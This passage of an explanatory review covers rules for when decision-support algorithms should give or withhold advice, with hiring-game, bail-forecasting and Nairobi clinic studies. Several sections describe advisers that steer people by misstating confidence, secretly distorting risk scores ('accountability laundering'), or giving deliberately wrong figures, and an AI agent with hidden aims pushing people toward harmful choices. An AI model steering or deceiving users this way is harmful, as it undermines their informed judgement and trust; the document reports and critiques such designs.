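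The split also shows when simpler rules are good enough. If managers obey every mark and their unmarked decisions stay the same, the response effect is zero and the triage rule is best. If they obey every mark and the tool must always send one, the automation benchmark is best. In other cases the designer needs to know the response effect. This is much harder to estimate because it depends on how people would react to a rule that perhaps nobody has used yet.

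### The decisions that advice would change

If a mark can move the manager only towards the recommended action (the monotonicity assumption), McLaughlin and Spiess can write the value of a rule as

average result of her active decisions
+ total effect of hiring, over the rejections that "hire" marks reverse, per applicant
− total effect of hiring, over the hires that "do not hire" marks reverse, per applicant.

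The effect of hiring is again Y(1) − Y(0). Applicants whose hiring decision the mark doesn't change drop out of the last two lines, so the choice of mark should depend on the average effect among those whose decision it would change. The automation benchmark uses the average effect among everyone with the same record, which can have the opposite sign.

| Applicants included | Average effect of hiring |
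|---|---|
| All 100 | +0.24 |
| The 30 whom the manager rejects | −0.60 |
| The 10 whose rejection she would reverse, if she chooses as well as in the example | +0.20 |

Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, proves that the best rule for giving recommendations can beat every rule for making the decisions directly. In the proof, each of two treatments is right for half the patients, and only the clinician can tell which patient needs which. A program that chose treatments itself would be right half the time. A program that could prompt the clinician either to use her own judgement or to give a default treatment would always prompt her to use her judgement, and every patient would get the right treatment. Real clinicians are less reliable, but the proof shows that a designer who ranks advice by how well it would work as an order can get much worse results.

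### Learning from mistakes

Suppose the company has records only from before it had a tool. It can't tell from them when managers would comply, whether they would change the decisions the tool leaves unmarked, or how either response would vary with the rule. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore work out the smallest gain each rule could produce across the possible responses, and choose the rule for which that gain is largest.

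Their solution starts with the manager's past mistakes. Let c_I be the cost of rejecting a good applicant and c_II the cost of hiring a bad one, as before. A new parameter, κ (kappa), describes how well she chooses when to comply. If κ is 3, she is at least three times as likely to comply when her own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right.

Consider a "do not hire" mark, which can change only her decisions to hire. Let m₁ be the share of those hires that are mistakes. If she gives up a share q of her correct hires, she gives up at least κq of her mistaken ones. The average gain per original hire is then at least

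q × [κ × m₁ × c_II − (1 − m₁) × c_I].

This is zero or more when

m₁ ≥ c_I / (c_I + κc_II).

The same reasoning applies to a "hire" mark. If m₀ is the share of her rejections that are mistakes, the mark is safe to send when

m₀ ≥ c_II / (c_II + κc_I).

The learning-from-mistakes rule stays silent if neither condition holds and sends the safe mark if only one does. If both hold, it sends the mark with the larger guaranteed gain, accounting for how many decisions each could change. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result if monotonicity holds, the manager complies at least sometimes where she is wrong, and having the tool does not, on average, worsen the decisions she makes by herself.

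In the example, 20% of the manager's hires and 20% of her rejections are mistakes. The table assumes that she gives way on all her mistakes. If she gave way on half of them, every gain and loss would halve, but the best message would stay the same.

| | "Hire" | "Do not hire" |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the mark can change | 30 rejections | 70 hires |
| Mistakes among them | 6 | 14 |
| Correct decisions among them | 24 | 56 |
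| Net gain if κ = 1 | 6 − 24 = −18 | 14 − 56 = −42 |
| Net gain if κ = 6 | 6 − 24/6 = 2 | 14 − 56/6 = 4.7 |

When κ is 1, both marks do harm, so the rule stays silent. The triage rule does too, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the two rules always agree when κ is 1. The triage rule depends on whether reversing all the manager's decisions of one kind would help. If she complies equally often on correct and mistaken decisions, she reverses a representative sample of them, which changes the size of the gain or loss but not its sign. The triage rule is therefore a cautious choice even for people who often ignore advice, provided that they are at least as likely to follow it when they are wrong as when they are right.

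When κ is 6, both marks help, and "do not hire" helps more because the manager makes more mistakes when she hires than when she rejects. The rule then advises against all 100 applicants, although 62 of them are good.

This result depends heavily on the losses from each kind of mistake. With the payoffs from earlier sections, the loss is 0.75 for rejecting a good applicant and 0.25 for hiring a bad one. The rule then still stays silent when κ is 1. It sends "hire" once κ exceeds about 1.3, and it doesn't send "do not hire" at any value of κ.

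It also depends on κ, which the company cannot learn from its old records. With equal costs, κ must exceed 4 before the rule sends any mark in the example. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed allow a rough comparison. For each study, we can divide how often clinicians who were wrong accepted correct advice by how often clinicians who were right switched to a wrong answer on bad advice. The ratio is between 1.5 and 3 in six studies and about 8 in the study of spinal X-rays. These ratios come from AI systems designed to recommend the correct diagnosis, so they may not apply to advice designed differently. Still, they suggest that a designer should not assume a κ of 6 without testing it. Someone who is most confident where she is most often wrong could even have a κ below 1, in which case the algorithm should stay silent more often.

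### Is this advice or steering?

A manager who sees "do not hire" will probably think that the applicant's record looks poor, but in the example the tool predicts that the applicant is more likely to be good than bad. The designer sends the mark because of what it will make her do, and counts on her to ignore it for most of the good applicants. Her decisions improve on average, but she could reasonably complain that the company is steering her instead of informing her. The applicants could complain too, since with κ at 6, about nine good people she would have hired lose the job because of a mark that contradicts the tool's prediction about them.

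The triage rule avoids this problem. It sometimes withholds the tool's assessment but never misstates it. The rule compares hiring everyone, rejecting everyone and leaving the decision to the manager, so it sends a mark only if that mark is also the best direct decision.

Withholding advice can also steer people. *From Text to Trust* (2025) used a model of people's behaviour to choose which AI-written analyses to show them. The selected analyses improved joint human-AI accuracy and reduced over-reliance, but the researchers worried about how easily the selection had swayed people. Withholding advice is less objectionable when a manager knows that silence only means "decide for yourself" and doesn't take it to mean that the tool found no problem.

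Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of deliberately misstating an algorithm's confidence in its advice. People answered questions such as which city a photograph showed, saw advice with a stated level of confidence, and could then revise their answers. The researchers had first modelled how people respond to advice, and used the model to find the confidence levels that would make final answers most accurate. The altered advice recommended the same answers with overstated confidence, and people did better with it on average. The researchers concede that overstating confidence can mislead users, and they do not propose it for practical use.

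### Decision aids as controllers

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, ask how far a designer could go in adjusting an algorithm's reports to offset people's biases. They imagine a loan manager who underestimates high probabilities. If an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying and the algorithm reports 80%, he acts as if the chance were 67%. If it reports 94%, he acts as if the chance were 80%, which is correct. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women. The algorithm reports 0.27 for a woman and 0.64 for a man who deserve the same treatment, so that the judge reaches the same decision, 0.4, for both.

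In this model, the designer can get the person to make any decision that some recommendation would lead them to make. The designer can also learn how the person responds from a period of truthful advice, as long as some cases that looked alike to the person came with different recommendations. This doesn't require an experiment, so the person may have no sign that the designer is learning how they respond.

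Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which the judge remains publicly responsible for decisions that the designer secretly controls. Their results are a theoretical limit because they assume that the algorithm knows the ideal decision and that the person has no private information. If the judge knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as a defendant's remorse, full control by the designer would remove the benefit of having a judge.

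The algorithm loses some control if the person realizes they are being steered and wants a different outcome. The judge corrects for the exaggeration, the algorithm exaggerates more, and the scores gradually lose their meaning. Xu and Dean show that when each side's strategy accounts for the other's, the algorithm can convey only coarse information, such as a range that contains the true risk. The more the two sides' aims differ, the less the advice can convey, and in the extreme case the algorithm sends the same message about everybody.

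### Offsetting a second adviser

A designer may also want to correct for advice that people get elsewhere. For example, a manager might ask a chatbot about an applicant after seeing the company's score. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) work out what an adviser should say if it can predict the chatbot's answer but does not know whether the person will consult the chatbot.

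Suppose the right estimate is 60, the manager's own estimate is also 60, and the chatbot will say 80. She takes a simple average of the estimates she has. If she never uses the chatbot, the company should say 60. If she always uses it, the company should say 40, because the average of 60, 40 and 80 is 60. If she uses it half the time, the formula gives about 54, and she misses the target either way, ending up at 57 without the chatbot and 65 with it. In general, the best advice shifts further from the chatbot's answer as the person becomes more likely to consult it. The remaining error is largest when it is uncertain whether she will consult the chatbot, and disappears when the company knows whether she will.

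Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simpler version with 69 people who forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. Participants saw two recommendations, one labelled as coming from their employer's AI and the other from a personal AI. In some rounds, the employer's recommendation was wrong by the same amount as the personal AI's but in the opposite direction. The average error in the final forecasts was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 in rounds with unadjusted advice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the method may not have helped.

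One reason is that people did not simply average the two recommendations. When they saw both, they gave about 35% of the weight to their own first forecast, 37% to the employer's AI and 28% to the personal AI. The researchers also calculated the offsetting advice from the true answer, which a real adviser would not have, and did not tell participants about the adjustment. An employee who discovered that her company's figures were deliberately wrong might stop using them, and the model does not allow for that.

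### Disclosing the rule or restricting it

The company could answer the steering objection by disclosing the rule. It could tell managers that "do not hire" marks a group in which they tend to hire too many bad applicants, and that most people in the group may still be good. A manager who understands this can combine it with what she heard in the interview. A plainer label, such as "check again before hiring", would be more honest, but the company would have to test it because managers might comply with it differently.

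Advice can still help people who know the rule behind it. In the hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants saw the complete rule and still did best with an algorithm that advised against hiring from one group, even though most of its applicants were good. But exaggerating a probability would stop working if people knew about it. If the loan manager knew that the algorithm showed 94% when the probability was 80%, he would presumably go back to acting as if the probability were 67%.

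OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that users of the company's consumer products should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. It also lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" as an aim. A secret rule that offsets a user's expected mistakes would be hard to reconcile with either statement, even if it helped the user.

The other reply is to let the designer choose only between the tool's honest recommendation and silence. In the example with equal costs, this rules out "do not hire". If κ is 6, the tool sends "hire" and the company gains 2 instead of 4.7. If κ is 1, the restriction makes no difference because silence was already best. A company that isn't sure of κ therefore gives up a possible gain, but avoids having to defend advice that contradicts its own predictions.

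How much this matters depends partly on whose goals the advice serves. A company may set hiring goals for its managers, but a customer or patient has not agreed to pursue the designer's goals. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed emotional problems with an AI agent. They shifted towards harmful options in about 42% of cases when the agent had hidden aims, compared with 13% when it was neutral. Della Penna notes that patients could reasonably want either kind of system. Some may prefer recommendations tuned to how their clinic really works, because those will help them most. Others may object to "opaque nudges" and want a treatment rule they can understand and contest.

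### Learning from randomised recommendations

A company can avoid guessing κ by running a trial. It chooses several rules, possibly including one that never gives a recommendation, and randomly assigns each applicant to one of them. For each kind of applicant, it then adopts the message that led to the best average result. McLaughlin and Spiess call this the intent-to-treat rule, after the practice in medical trials of comparing patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it.

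The company only has to compare what it gained under each rule, counting each rejection as zero. It doesn't need to know which managers complied or why, since the results already include their responses. Nor does it need to know how rejected applicants would have performed.

A trial would still be much better at detecting harmful advice than at choosing between two fairly good rules. In the example with equal costs, about 360 applicants in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the loss from 42 to 24. The same chance of detecting the gain from 42 to 44 would take about 22,000 in each group, all with similar records.

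The method also assumes that managers respond to a given message the same way regardless of which rule produced it. But the final rule may combine messages from several rules in the trial, and managers may respond differently to a combination they have never used. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) similarly assumes that the actions of drivers and householders depend only on the recommendation and the situation.

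The hiring experiment gives a reason to doubt the assumption that responses do not depend on the rule. When McLaughlin and Spiess applied the method to their results, it selected a rule they had already tested, with which participants made 78.8% of decisions correctly. Participants using another tested rule had made 81.6% correctly. If the assumption held, only chance could explain why the method did not select the better rule. A company should therefore test the combined rule as a whole before adopting it.

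### What data each method needs

Many designers will have only ordinary records, which show what people decided and what happened next. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, describe how to build a medical recommender from such records. For each patient, the system estimates a range for a treatment's effect. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system makes no recommendation. They applied the approach to patients with heart failure who developed kidney injury in hospital, and their estimates suggest it could improve on current treatment.

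Here the algorithm stays silent because the designer doesn't know which option is better, whereas under the triage rule it stays silent because the person decides better. The approach also requires that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Gutman and colleagues stress that no one can confirm this from the data, and recommend checking how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the results.

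Private information violates this requirement. In the example, the company's records show that 56 of its 70 hires were good. If the company assumes that the rejected applicants were similar, it will conclude that 80% of all applicants are good and that hiring everyone would raise its total from 42 to 60, when it would actually lower the total to 24.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
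| Automation benchmark | Applicants' records, and how both hiring and rejecting would turn out | People follow every mark |
| Triage rule (κ = 1) | The same, plus people's unassisted decisions | People comply at least as often where they are wrong, and using a tool doesn't worsen the decisions they make themselves |
| Learning from mistakes with another κ | The same as for the triage rule | The chosen κ is right |
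| Silence when the effect is uncertain | Records, past decisions and their outcomes | No unrecorded factor affects both decision and outcome, and similar cases sometimes got each option |
| Controlling the final decision | Past recommendations and decisions, what the person saw, and the ideal decision | The person has no private information and does not adapt |
| Offsetting a second adviser | The other adviser's likely answer, how often people consult it, and the weight they give each source | People do not notice or adapt |
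| Intent-to-treat rule | Records and actual outcomes under several randomly assigned rules | Responses to a message do not depend on the rule |

The triage and learning-from-mistakes rules are easiest to use when the correct answer becomes known whatever the person decides, as when a later test shows whether a radiologist read a scan correctly. The designer then only has to estimate, for each kind of case, how often people choose each option and how often each choice is wrong. In hiring and bail, where the decision hides one of the outcomes, a randomised trial may be easier to justify than the assumptions needed to fill in the missing results.

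## Experiments in which the algorithm speaks only some of the time

The rules in the previous section depend on guesses about how people respond to advice and to its absence. Researchers have tried selective advice in an online hiring game, in a forecasting task based on real defendants, and in clinics in Nairobi.

### A hiring game with divided information

McLaughlin and Spiess designed a game in which the person and the algorithm each had useful information that the other lacked. Players considered 25 imaginary applicants, one at a time, and tried to hire only the good ones. They knew whether each applicant wanted a job in engineering, sales or communications. The algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Players could consult a chart of the whole pool, which showed how role and type together determined who was good. The pool below fits all the figures McLaughlin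 and Spiess report.

| Type | Two engineers | Two sales applicants | One communications applicant | Good applicants, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | bad | bad | 2 |
| B | good | good | bad | 4 |
| C | good | good | bad | 4 |
| D | good | good | good | 5 |
| E | good | bad | good | 3 |

Someone who knew only the roles would do best to hire everyone except the communications applicants, and would be right about 19 of the 25. Someone who knew only the types would do best to reject type A and hire the rest, and would also be right about 19. Each party alone could therefore reach 76% accuracy.

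Of the 1,675 people who began the survey, about 35% failed questions about how the game worked and could not continue. The 1,083 who finished each won a $2 bonus if one of their decisions, chosen at random, was correct, so both kinds of mistake cost them the same. They did not learn whether their decisions were right.

The researchers randomly assigned about 120 players to receive no advice and about 240 players to each of four sets of recommendations. Each set was the best under a different assumption about the players.

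- The predictive rule is the automation benchmark, which assumes that players obey every mark.
- The complementary rule assumes that players will hire engineers whatever the mark, so it gives the best advice for the other applicants. Only one of the three type-E applicants outside engineering is good, so it marks type E "do not hire".
- The triage rule assumes that players obey every mark but use the role well when there is no mark. It is silent on types B and C, where the role is enough to make the right decision.
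- The complementary triage rule combines the last two ideas.

In the table, the "obeyed" column is the triage effect, measured here as the share of decisions that would have been right if players had obeyed the advice. The last column is what a player would have scored by making perfect use of the role, the chart and the advice. Both columns can be calculated from the pool and the unadvised group's decisions.

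| Rule | A | B and C | D | E | Obeyed | Actual players | Perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | silence | silence | silence | silence | – | 69.5% | 76% |
| Predictive | do not hire | hire | hire | hire | 76% | 76.2% | 84% |
| Triage | do not hire | silence | hire | hire | 75% | 78.8% | 92% |
| Complementary triage | do not hire | silence | hire | do not hire | 71% | 80.1% | 96% |
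| Complementary | do not hire | hire | hire | do not hire | 72% | 81.6% | 92% |

Players with the predictive rule did better than players without advice, but only as well as the algorithm could have done alone. Each of the other three groups beat both the unadvised players and the best algorithm by a statistically significant margin, so all three achieved complementarity. If players had always followed the complementary rule, only 72% of their decisions would have been right. It was still the best advice because players usually ignored its recommendations to reject an engineer.

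The best-performing rule always gave advice. Its lead over complementary triage is small enough to be due to chance, and a perfect player would have done better with complementary triage, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. Actual players benefited less from silence because they used the role inconsistently. Without advice, they hired applicants for each role about as often as such applicants were good. If 60% of sales applicants are good, a player who hires a random 60% of them is right 52% of the time, whereas a player who hires all of them is right 60% of the time. A designer deciding when an algorithm should stay silent therefore needs to know how well people use their private information, as well as whether they have it.

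Complicated advice may also have confused some players. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong. With the predictive rule, these players did about as well as the others, but with the other three rules they did no better than a person or algorithm could alone. The gains came from the 585 who answered every question correctly. Because players answered these questions after being assigned a rule, those who passed on a harder rule may have been more able. The pattern is still a reason to check that people understand a subtle rule when giving it to them.

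The game was also unusually favourable to selective advice. Players could tell from a role exactly when they could safely ignore the algorithm. The researchers also knew everything the players knew, whereas a company rarely knows what its managers learn in interviews.

### What the unadvised decisions would have suggested

McLaughlin and Spiess then asked what a designer could have recommended using only data from the unadvised group. They applied the learning-from-mistakes rule, which uses past mistakes and an assumed value of κ. κ is how many times more likely people are to comply where they are wrong than where they are right.

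The type-E decisions illustrate how much depends on κ. Of every 100 decisions unadvised players made about type-E applicants, 67 were hires and 33 were rejections. About 24 of the hires and 17.5 of the rejections were mistakes. The table shows the net number of decisions each mark would correct if players reversed all the mistakes it could affect (or, when κ is 0.5, half the mistakes and all the correct decisions).

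| κ | "Hire" | "Do not hire" | Message the rule sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.8 | −30.8 | silence |
| 1 | +2.0 | −18.8 | "hire" |
| 3 | +12.3 | +9.8 | "hire" |
| 6 | +14.9 | +17.0 | "do not hire" |

The message changes from silence to "hire" when κ reaches about 0.9, and to "do not hire" at about 4.1. "Do not hire" does better at high κ because it can correct more mistakes, since players hired type-E applicants twice as often as they rejected them.

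For type D the rule sends "hire" at any κ, since every type-D applicant is good. It also sends "hire" for types B and C once κ is close to 1, and "do not hire" for type A once κ passes about 1.3. Between 1.3 and 4.1, this is the predictive rule, and players who used it scored 76.2%. Above 4.1, it becomes the complementary rule, and players scored 81.6%. The designer has to guess κ. A high value was reasonable here because players could easily see that they should ignore a "do not hire" mark on an engineer.

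When κ is 1, learning from mistakes is the same as triage, but it does not produce the triage rule that the researchers tested. That rule was silent on types B and C because a sensible player needs no help with them. But when real players rejected such applicants, they were wrong more than half the time, so a triage rule based on their actual decisions sends "hire". A designer who assumes that experts use their knowledge well could make the same mistake and build an algorithm that is silent too often.

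### Why the intent-to-treat rule chose a weaker set of advice

The intent-to-treat rule copies the most successful message for each personality type. This resulted in the triage rule, even though the triage group did 2.8 percentage points worse than the complementary group. As the previous section noted, this could happen only by chance if people's responses to a message did not depend on the rule.

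Given the same messages, players in other groups must have made better decisions than the triage group, by at least 2.8 points on average across the five types. Some of this gap is due to luck, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours groups that happened to do well.

The pool suggests another reason. A "hire" mark gave players different information under different rules.

| Rule | Sales applicants marked "hire" who are good | Communications applicants marked "hire" who are good |
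|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Triage | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Complementary | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Complementary triage | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

A careful player should hire a sales applicant whom the predictive rule marks "hire", but has no reason to prefer hiring to rejecting one whom the triage rule marks "hire". Silence gave players no information in the group without advice, but under the triage rule it meant that the applicant was type B or C.

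Players plausibly reacted to these differences, since they could all see the rule and the pool, but McLaughlin and Spiess did not test this directly. If they did react, explaining a rule well makes it less safe to combine messages from separate trials, even though it seems to have helped players use the advice.

### Predicting when a person needs advice

In the hiring game, the algorithm chose its message before the player decided. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) instead asked people for a first answer and used it to decide whether to give advice. They had looked at an earlier experiment in which people made a forecast, saw an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. The person's first forecast was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those, people made their forecast worse after seeing the advice.

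In their own experiment, 1,096 online workers each read short descriptions of 50 real American defendants. For each defendant, they estimated the chance, in steps of ten percentage points, that the person would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The researchers used only defendants whom courts had released, so they knew what had happened in every case. The results may not apply to defendants whom judges detained.

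To decide when to show advice, Noti and Chen trained a second model on 6,250 forecasts that 250 people had made without advice in an earlier study. For each forecast, they recorded whether the algorithm's estimate had been closer to the truth than the person's. The model learned to predict this from the description of the defendant, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate. In the new experiment, people saw the algorithm's estimate only when the model predicted that it would be more accurate than theirs. They could then change their answer to any value.

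In this method, the designer controls only whether people see the algorithm's estimate and never alters it, which avoids the misleading recommendations discussed in the previous section.

The researchers compared this learned timing with four alternatives. One group never got advice, one always saw it after making a first estimate, and one saw it at random in up to 30% of cases. The last group saw it exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person's estimate, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the outcome. This group's results show how much could be gained from better timing.

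The researchers scored each estimate in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone estimates a 40% risk for a defendant who causes no trouble, the error is 0.4, so the linear score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the quadratic score is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The quadratic score, which was used to calculate bonuses, rewards people for giving their honest probability.

| When people saw advice | Quadratic score | Linear score | Adopted the advice exactly when it differed from their estimate |
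|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| When the model predicted a need | 0.781 | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72.3% |
| *Algorithm alone* | *about 0.80* | *about 0.60* | – |

People scored better on both measures with learned timing than with constant advice. Random timing was no better than constant advice on one measure and worse on the other, so withholding advice helped only when it was well timed. The model showed advice in 37% of cases, and it was right to show or withhold advice 74% of the time. The perfectly timed group's scores suggest that a better model could help much more.

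People with learned timing beat the algorithm on the linear score but not on the quadratic one, so this is weak evidence of complementarity. About three in ten defendants in the data broke their release terms, so someone who estimated 30% for everyone would get a quadratic score of about 0.78 or 0.79, roughly the same as the group with learned timing. Someone who estimated 0% for everyone would get a linear score of about 0.7, better than any group. The experiment is better evidence about when to give advice than about whether people should make these forecasts at all.

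Learned timing also shifted people's errors from false alarms toward missed risks. If a court treated any estimate above 30% as high risk, people with learned timing would wrongly flag 23% of the defendants who kept their release terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they would miss 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42%. A court that cared more about missed risks than false alarms might prefer constant advice.

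### Rare advice and what people learn from it

People who saw advice only sometimes were more than twice as likely to adopt it as people who always saw it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. In the group shown advice at random times, people who saw it less often also tended to adopt it more (the correlation between frequency and adoption was −0.23).

Neither comparison isolates the effect of giving advice less often. People who got advice at times selected by the model also saw a warning that their estimate was likely to have a high error, which the constant-advice group did not see. People who got advice at random times saw a neutral message, but the system never showed them advice that matched their own estimate. How often they saw advice therefore depended partly on how often they agreed with the algorithm, and people who often agree with it may also be more willing to follow it.

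Well-timed advice also seems to have helped people learn. Everyone had the same information when making their first estimates, so differences between groups in those estimates must come from earlier advice or from chance. First estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 52.5% of cases for people without advice, 58.0% with constant advice and 62.5% with learned timing. This share rose during the experiment only in the groups with learned or perfect timing. As people improved, the model gave them less advice.

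The improvement was much weaker when the researchers compared first estimates with what defendants actually did. Only the perfectly timed group improved steadily on both scores. Fifty cases may be too few for people to learn much from an imperfect adviser.

Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm. People without advice gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their estimates overall. The algorithm never gave a zero. People who always saw its estimates rarely did either (2.2% of first estimates), while those with learned timing gave zeros about as often as people without advice (11.0%). Selective advice may therefore preserve some of the useful differences between people's judgments and the algorithm's.

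### Advising only where people are likely to listen

Noti and Chen's model predicts whether the algorithm will be more accurate, but not whether the person will accept its advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, propose a method, TeamRules, that considers both. It learns simple if-then rules from a person's past decisions, gives more weight to cases where the person would probably accept advice, and applies a penalty each time the advice contradicts the person. It gives no advice if no rule applies to a case or if the predicted chance of acceptance is below 50%.

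The researchers tested TeamRules only on simulated people. The table shows the share of wrong loan decisions for three of them, with no penalty for contradicting them.

| Simulated person | Alone | Always advised | With TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice only where they are weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Mostly accepts advice where they are weak, but not always | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
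| Accepts advice only where they are strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Constant advice was best for the person who knew exactly when to accept it, and very harmful for the third person, who accepted it in the wrong cases. TeamRules prevented this harm by giving the third person no advice, but it also did nothing to correct their own mistakes, which they made in more than a fifth of cases. Any method that advises only where people will listen has this limit, because it gives no advice to people who are confident and wrong, and does not try to change how they respond.

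These results assume that TeamRules has exact information about when each person would accept advice. To estimate this for a real person, the designer would need that person's past decisions, stated confidence and reactions to earlier advice that contradicted their judgment.

### An assistant that interrupts clinicians

Unnecessary advice in a clinic takes time away from patients. Clinicians who see too many needless alerts may also start to ignore them all, which is known as alert fatigue. Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, had to deal with this when it built an assistant called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

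*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company developed and tested it. The first version gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background. Each time a clinician finishes an important part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or medicine list, the software sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns one of three colours.

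- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

The company randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the assistant from late January to mid-April 2025. The comparison covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with access and 18,990 visits to 49 without. A panel of 108 outside doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. The main results come from March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the assistant. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

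| Part of the visit | Errors without the assistant | Errors with it | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The first-month reductions for diagnosis and treatment are small enough to be due to chance. The software also ran for clinicians without the assistant, in what the researchers call shadow mode, but didn't display its output, so the researchers could compare warnings in both groups. At first, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning was almost the same in both groups, between 35% and 40%. It later fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% for the others.

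### What it took to get the assistant used

Much of the work concerned timing. The developers first considered checking a record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The final version checks each part of the record sooner. Early in the rollout, the advice still arrived too late because responses were slow, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

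The threshold for a red warning mattered as much. In early tests, the assistant gave too many warnings about incomplete medical histories. Its requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so the developers relaxed that standard. Missing vital signs still triggered a red warning. The developers also stopped the assistant from asking for tests that the clinics could not perform.

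An early version showed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. The green tick showed them that the check had finished.

Technical changes were not enough, so managers and respected colleagues coached clinicians, discussed cases in which a warning had improved care, and asked those who wrote their notes after the visit to write them during it. The company also told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues. Only clinicians with the assistant got this feedback, so the later results measure the combined effect of the assistant and the coaching.

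The clinicians with the assistant also began to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, but it did not fall among the other clinicians.

The outside doctors judged only the written records, so an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it is. The largest improvement was in recorded histories. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

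Patients' own reports did not show a clear benefit. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and callers reached fewer than four in ten patients.

### The later randomised trial

A trial of almost the same assistant began in the same network four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

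Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the assistant, with five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range was from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

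Expert reviewers again rated clinicians' records, including their diagnoses and treatment plans, more highly when the clinicians had the assistant. The trial found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Better records therefore do not guarantee that more patients recover.

Agweyu and colleagues also give detailed figures on how clinicians responded to red warnings. The reviewers examined 1,000 of them.

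| What the clinician did | Share of red warnings |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The reviewers considered 92% of the warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. Too little reliance on the advice therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than too much, although a clinician who examined the patient may have had good reasons that were not in the record.

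Unlike the first study, the trial did not add incentives for clinicians to use the assistant, which may be one reason for its weaker result. Another possible reason is that some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the assistant in the earlier study and kept the habits they learned.

The assistant might also prevent rare but serious mistakes that a trial of this size cannot measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an abnormal heart sound in an infant. She says she would have sent the child home if AI Consult had not prompted her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. One such case cannot show how often the assistant helps. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death.

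### What each system had to know about the person

These systems needed different information to decide when to be silent.

| System | What it used about the person | Where this came from | How silence can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage rules in the hiring game | What a sensible player could infer from the role | The researchers designed the game | People use their private information badly |
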